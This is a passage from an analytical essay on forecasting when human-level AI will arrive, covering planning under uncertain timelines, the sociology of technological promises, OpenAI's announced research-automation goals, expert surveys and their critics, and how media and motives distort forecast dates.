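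Waiting for a warning sign before acting works well when the response is quick, as when a company delays a release, but badly when the response takes longer to prepare than the warning allows. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and train inspectors, and the warning sign appears one year before the danger. The government then has to start two years before the sign appears, so it needs a forecast.

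The warning sign may also never come. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord notes that people learned to regulate cars and other technologies from accidents that were bad but manageable. If AI speeds up its own development and five years of progress happen in one, society could miss the smaller accidents that would have prompted it to act. But he expects warning signs to help if progress is gradual. An agreement between the US and China seems unlikely to many people now, but he thinks it could become much easier once leaders see the danger for themselves.

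### False precision and missed dates

A single date makes people think that forecasters know more than they do. Ord complains that if someone gives a median of four years, almost everybody hears "between three and five", even if the forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance that AI arrives within a year and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, the most likely presidential term for AI to arrive in had only a 35% chance, so a planner who prepared only for that term would probably prepare for the wrong one.

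Ord wants forecasters to publish their whole spread of dates instead of keeping quiet. He also warns officials against using uncertainty to justify picking whichever date suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't ignore the danger because experts also find it plausible that it won't erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to disappear is no better, because it will probably last until AI arrives, when there will only be time for hasty responses.

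Forecasters can still be embarrassed by a missed date even if they published a range. Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If transformative AI takes until 2035, people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence when that influence matters most.

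Mowshowitz replies that people should concentrate on what happens next, not on past mistakes in forecasting. That is sound advice for planning, but it doesn't help a forecaster whom officials have stopped believing. The AI Futures Project has made the problem worse for itself. In its November forecast, it left a substantial chance that 2027 would end without AI that matches top experts. But it said in the title of the announcement that the intelligence explosion looks set to "happen in 2027 after all", and many more people will remember the title than the odds.

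A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of disaster next year but says nothing, for fear of looking foolish if it doesn't happen, also does harm by leaving others unprepared. The best compromise is probably to recommend actions that would be sensible even if AI arrives late, and to say so in advance.

### What happens to long projects

If everyone plans for the earliest plausible date, nobody does the work that takes ten years. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for AGI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may neglect the chance that it arrives later. He himself was unsure whether to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now counts it among the best things he has done, because many people working on those threats tell him it inspired them. His example shows what people can lose by assuming there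 is no time, though one success picked out afterwards does not show that most such projects are worth the risk.

He proposes that different people prepare for different dates. Those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government should not give it up because AI might come first. Coefficient Giving does something like this, with one team planning for AI within a few years and others organised by subject. Mowshowitz applies the same idea to individual plans. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 date allows, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes uneventfully.

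A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. If important discoveries come from curiosity, asking when a project will produce results may exclude the best projects. Dividing the work by date does not help, because nobody knows which date such a project belongs to. The only real protection is to set aside some money and time without asking when the work will produce results. Anthropic's team has kept some basic research on how models think, though its announcement emphasizes present-day safety.

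### The chance of early arrival

For most of these decisions, the median date is less useful than the chance that AI arrives early. Suppose an emergency plan costs 1 unit to prepare and would prevent 20 units of harm if AI arrives within three years. The plan is worth preparing if the chance of AI arriving that soon is above 5%. It is therefore worthwhile by the estimate of Ord, who gives a 10% chance, but not by that of someone who has the same median of 2038 and gives a 2% chance.

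Planners can use surveys to estimate the chance of early arrival, but the wording of the question affects these estimates as much as it affects the median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, while the other half, who were asked in different words, gave it the same chance by 2033. These answers are now three years old.

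The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more up to date, but its published figures give little information about the next few years. They imply a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists, but they don't show how much of that chance falls before 2030. The panel's answers about rapid progress by 2030 don't provide the missing figure, because they are predictions of the panel's own opinion.

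Todd found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated recent AI progress, which is a reason to suspect that the probabilities they give for early arrival are too low. But the forecasts he scored were mainly about benchmarks and revenue, and nobody knows how large the correction should be.

Models come closest to what a planner needs, because they give a probability for every year, but their probabilities for the early years are unstable. In March 2026 Kokotajlo gave AI a 27% chance of matching top experts at virtually everything by 2028. By November he and his colleagues gave it 35–65% before 2028 began. Someone deciding whether to start a two-year project would have to take this change into account, but someone preparing the emergency plan could ignore it, because every figure is far above 5%.

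The AI Futures Project's figures are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. That suits a government considering a pause, which needs to know what would happen without one, but Hannah needs a forecast that includes the chance of a pause. If the chance of AI arriving before she finishes is 60% without a pause, and she puts the chance of a pause long enough to prevent that at 30%, her own figure should be 42% (0.7 × 0.6).

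## Attention, money and authority in public forecasts

Many more people argue about dates for human-level AI than will ever use one to choose a career or design a policy. Part of the reason is that a public forecast can bring attention, money and authority to the person who makes it. Sociologists had studied this effect in forecasts about other technologies for decades before AI companies began to announce dates.

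### How a promise gathers support

The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, studies how promises affect science and technology. New fields such as nanotechnology rely heavily on claims about their future, and the network observes that early claims often turn out to be wildly exaggerated. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is the usual overview of this research. Its central idea is that promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to arrive.

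A promise also creates obligations. Brown and Michael (2003) explain in *A Sociology of Expectations* that the sociologist Harro van Lente treats a technological promise as a kind of tacit contract. Once people have given money or changed their plans because of the promise, they expect results, and what was only a possibility becomes a requirement.

Brown and Michael studied transplants of animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, a British company expected to be running clinical trials by 1996. About ten years later, most of the researchers, surgeons and officials they interviewed found the early optimism naive. But that optimism had already influenced how the government supervised the field. One regulator recalled that the supervisory committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because whole-organ transplants had seemed imminent, even though animal cells might also have had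 uses in the brain.

The promise brought in money, but human immune systems still rejected pig organs. Money may do more to speed up AI, because much of its progress depends on computing power that companies can buy. In the corrected version of Cotra's model, the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of 10.7 each year. Ten times as much spending would therefore bring the date forward by about a year (log 10 ÷ log 10.7 ≈ 0.97). On those figures, enthusiasm alone could bring human-level AI sooner, but it could not move the date from 2060 to 2030.

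A forecast can help prevent what it predicts. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 and is calling for a pause. If governments agree to a pause, the predicted date will be wrong, partly because people believed the forecast.

### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern when he studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they have seen how it is made. People one step away, who use the results, are much more confident. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders and supporters of a rival technology. Senator Barry Goldwater, for example, preferred bombers and doubted that the missiles were as accurate as people claimed.

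Brown and Michael found something similar when they asked about stem cells, the next great hope after animal organs. The head of a kidney patients' organisation said patients now had more faith in stem cells, and a kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles this time. A biotechnology researcher, however, predicted that stem cells would run into the same barriers.

Some surveys of AI dates fit the pattern. Newspaper readers in Walsh's 2017 survey were more confident in their dates than AI experts were. The national security practitioners, who have to act on forecasts of AI but don't build it, also seemed unusually confident. But the curve describes confidence, and a person can be very unsure about a date and still expect it to be early.

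Company leaders seem to be an exception, since they are close to the research and often sound certain. Brown and Michael allow for this by saying that a scientist may be cautious as a researcher but confident as an entrepreneur looking for investment. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a doubtful insider counts as a researcher and a confident one as an entrepreneur. A better test would compare what the same people say in private and in public.

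It is also unclear who counts as close to the knowledge. Missile engineers had test results for what they were judging, but nobody has tested a human-level AI. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that producers and users of knowledge are often hard to tell apart, and that modellers are sometimes slower than some users to notice faults in their own models. Being closest to AI research may therefore make people cautious without making their dates more accurate.

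### OpenAI's date for an automated researcher

A date that a company announces for its own product is partly a forecast and partly a plan. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave dates of September 2026 for an AI "research intern" and March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he was answering a question about when AGI would happen. He said the term had become overloaded and offered the company's goal instead. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that he also conceded OpenAI might fail completely.

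A company that sets a public deadline for a project can influence whether it meets that deadline, because it can move staff and computers to the project and decide what counts as success. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the September goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition, but a stricter judge might have required the system to work with less help.

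The goal for 2028 is even harder to judge, because its wording has changed.

| When | What OpenAI said about March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Its goal is a "true automated AI researcher" |
| June 2026 | AI may do a "significant fraction" of its research, in tandem with its staff |
| September 2026 | It is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher |

The June version comes from *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, took it as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. But *Built for broad benefit* still lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki expect people to keep setting the direction of research, while Fortune (2026) describes the 2028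 system as able to set its own research questions. If OpenAI has a system in March 2028 that does most of the research work on questions chosen by its staff, that would meet the June version but arguably not the original.

A near date that OpenAI has a reason to meet is still useful information about its plans. The company knew more than outsiders about its unreleased models, and it named the intern date eleven months in advance. The date is weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict AI in general, because the company had far more control over this result than over when the whole field reaches human level.

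### Money and authority

Altman announced these dates on the day OpenAI completed its move to a new corporate structure (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). The company was planning to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. Companies with such plans benefit if investors expect powerful AI soon.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes the broadest version of this argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype is brief because people soon see whether the product works. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check them, and they can keep attracting money for years. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, which raised up to $40 billion with the stated aim of paying for AGI research.

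The paper also asserts that leaders' shifting dates often reflect funding cycles. Its evidence is a list of statements, including Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028; Altman's September 2024 estimate of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence; and a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These statements come from different people and concern different events, so they cannot show that anyone's date shifted. Legg's date has hardly moved since about 2000. A proper test would track each leader's date for one event and check whether the leader switched to an earlier date before the company raised money.

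The idea of deep hype fits some of these statements better than others. "A few thousand days" could mean 2,000, ending in March 2030, or 5,000, ending in June 2038, which makes the forecast difficult to prove wrong. But OpenAI's goals for September 2026 and March 2028 are close enough for people to remember them and complain if the company misses them.

Authority is harder to measure than money. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's is about a thousand words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Both men deny being prophets but make prophecies anyway, present AGI as the next step in history, admit to risks within a hopeful story, and imply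 that companies like their own are needed to make AGI go well.

The two companies compete and have reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the resemblance comes at least partly from their position in the industry. But two essays are a small sample, and without others by academics or the heads of other kinds of company, it is hard to tell whether these moves are specific to AI companies or common to anyone who writes hopefully about the future. Barkett also acknowledges that close reading cannot show whether readers were persuaded, and deliberately does not assess whether the predictions are accurate.

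The more convincing part of the argument is that few people outside the leading companies know what the newest systems can do, so the public depends on the companies to describe them. Independent assessments such as METR's study of Anthropic reduce that dependence, though the company still decides which evidence the assessors may publish.

### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object to asking scientists for dates and probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that such surveys treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. They think a few powerful people dominate public debate, and wanted to know whether ordinary researchers agree with those people.

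The survey was sent to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. More than three-quarters worked in universities or other research organisations.

The most quoted result comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The UCL group sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, placing each answer in up to three.

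| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues take the last figure as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in media and policy. But the figure depends on how they divided the categories. They put one answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment (1.0%), and another about AGI approaching before people are ready under safety (1.6%). AI Impacts would have counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Existential risk, disempowerment, safety, alignment and control, and advanced AI (2.0%) add up to at most 12%. That is a minority, but a larger share than any single worry in the table.

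A person's greatest worry is also weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who is sure that AI will spread misinformation, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will destroy humanity, might well name misinformation as their greatest worry. The UCL result is therefore compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more.

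The objection to prediction surveys is fair against headlines that give only a median, but less fair against the surveys themselves. The AI Impacts surveys record each respondent's uncertainty and the wide disagreement between respondents. The UCL survey included a question on whether AGI is "inevitable", without defining AGI. Of those who answered, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree, so this question hides more disagreement than a question about dates does.

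O'Donovan and colleagues contrast prediction surveys with one that asked 475 members of an AI association to reflect on their own field. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That view is also a forecast, but it has no deadline, so nobody can say when it has failed.

The UCL group also concludes that its results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that those furthest from a technology believe in it most. But its comparison with the British public suggests the opposite. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. MacKenzie's curve does allow for sceptical outsiders, but testing it would require a group between researchers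 and the public, such as investors or managers who buy AI systems, and the survey did not include one.

The answers are also old. The UCL group published them about twenty months after collecting them, and AI advanced a great deal in that time. The answers are still good evidence of the range of worries researchers had in mid-2024, including many that a survey about dates would have missed.

### Who pays for the AI Impacts surveys

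Critics of the AI Impacts surveys also ask who funds them. According to Scientific American, AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to see AI as a threat to human survival. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement setting the agenda for the industry and its regulation.

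The more specific complaints were about the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it, and that such vague ideas distract people from urgent problems.

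Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers worry about extinction, and that at least one survey should include the question. She accepted that she could do little about complaints that her group consists of effective altruists, but noted that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to destroy humanity. She said her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think".

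The funders' views seem to have had little effect on the dates. In 2022 AI Impacts published a date twenty years later than the one given by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. It was close to the date Walsh had found in a separate survey. An organisation trying to please its funders would have had reason to report an earlier date.

Funding could still influence which questions a survey contains. The January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance of extinction, for example, depended on a survey asking for that figure. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face also criticises the choice of respondents, because AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She suspects that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she did, and AI Impacts' own check found that much-cited researchers did respond less often than others.

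### Comparisons with religion

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". The novelist Ken MacLeod had nicknamed it "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. Kurzweil's version clearly resembles a religious vision because it offers escape from death and a transformed humanity by about 2045.

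A related criticism is that prophets gain status from making predictions. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies to the singularity the philosopher Karl Popper's 1945 criticism of people who claimed to know the laws of history. Popper thought it flattering to belong to a small group who can foresee the future. He also thought such people ran little risk of exposure, because they could always fall back on less sweeping predictions. Perone objects to presenting personal predictions as science, not to imagining the future.

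Kurzweil replies that his dates come from data on the exponential growth of computing, and that his critics wrongly expect progress to be linear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 wrote a set of principles for people hoping to bring about the singularity, described it as a secular event that people would have to work for. In a comment on Perone, a former analyst at the research firm Gartner says forecasters can learn from their mistakes if they write down their facts and reasoning beforehand. He says audits found that his team of security researchers was right about 82% of the time.

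These replies answer the charge that every forecast of this kind is prophecy, but they don't make Kurzweil's trend a law. Popper's objection still applies to anyone who treats past growth as a guarantee. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in 2008 when he said that processing power is not "pixie dust", and Hans Moravec's prediction for 2010 failed for that reason. More recent progress has come from much more computing power together with better algorithms, so Pinker was right that computing power isn't enough by itself, though it has mattered a great deal.

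The comparison with religion may explain why some people find the singularity attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People also turn to medicine to postpone death, and vaccines work. The tests of the Maes-Garreau law gave no sign that most forecasters place human-level AI just before their own deaths. Many people who predict early dates hope they are wrong, because they expect a catastrophe. Some ask governments to delay it, which religious believers who predict catastrophes seldom do.

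### Which dates reach the news

Most people learn about forecasts from news reports, which tend to give earlier dates or more certainty than the forecasts themselves. Altman described March 2028 as a goal, but TechRadar promised "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline. According to the headline of Bellan's article, OpenAI "will have" a legitimate AI researcher by then, and The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction".

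Reports drop conditions and alternatives in the same way. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and a report that keeps only the first half presents a possibility as a forecast. The journalist Kevin Roose, whom Taylor quotes, expected companies to *claim* in 2026 or 2027, or sooner, that they had created AGI. A careless reader could mistake this for a prediction that AGI would exist by then.

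A newspaper can give a false impression of expert opinion by quoting accurately but selectively. Suppose researchers' dates are spread evenly from 2027 to 2127, and a reporter interviews ten researchers at random and prints only the earliest date. The median researcher's date is 2077, but the printed date will on average be about 2036 (2027 + 100 ÷ 11).

It is unclear how often this happens. Adamczewski counted articles about the 2023 survey and found that nearly all those that gave a date quoted only the earlier of the survey's two, which is some evidence. But newspapers also gave a lot of attention to the AI Futures Project's move to later dates at the end of 2025. Reporters may simply prefer surprising dates, and early ones are usually more surprising.

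### From motive to error

O'Donovan and colleagues sensibly advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology. But people often wrongly treat a forecaster's motive for giving an early date as evidence that AI will come late.

Suppose Greta thinks there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and then hears a company leader predict it. She believes the leader would say this 90% of the time if it were true, and 60% of the time if it were false, because it helps to raise money. Her new estimate should be

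(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

If Greta thinks early AI has a 30% chance, how far a prediction of it should move her depends on how often the speaker would make that prediction when it was false. An independent expert who would make it 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false should raise her estimate to 66%. If a leader would make it 90% of the time in either case, she should ignore the leader and stay at 30%. A motive can make a leader's prediction worthless as evidence, but she would have a reason to go below 30% only if leaders were more likely to predict early AI when it was false than when it was true.

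Interests can also conflict. A company that predicts powerful AI soon may attract both investors and regulators. Academics who want attention for present-day harms have a reason to doubt early dates, and scholars of science and society have a reason to recommend more research in their own field. Brown and Michael admit that their theory is subject to the processes it describes.

People who guess at forecasters' motives can also get the direction of the bias wrong. A commenter on *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of Cotra's model on Astral Codex Ten, had assumed that people chose early dates because they wanted to live to see AGI. The commenter later decided that forecasts like Cotra's had been biased towards late dates, and now finds it "actively misleading" to adjust forecasts for what forecasters might want.

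The record of 2025 and 2026 supports that warning. Company leaders had the clearest financial motive of any group, and Todd found them slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, who had much less to gain, were too pessimistic by a larger margin. Epoch AI found that the enthusiasts who answered AI Digest's survey did not generally overestimate benchmark progress in 2025.

AI company leaders' accuracy over a year or two is a poor reason to trust their promises about the 2030s. They can see the next model before the public does, but they can't see a system that nobody has started to build. They also have less to lose if a distant forecast is wrong. Brown and Michael observe that entrepreneurs profit as soon as a promise raises the value of their shares, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the harm if it fails years later.

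Anonymous forecasts from the staff of AI companies would be a better way to detect exaggeration by their leaders than speculating about motives. If the people who build the models privately gave much later dates than their leaders gave in public, outsiders would know roughly how much to add to the public dates. If the dates were the same, the leaders would probably be saying what they believe, though they could still be wrong.
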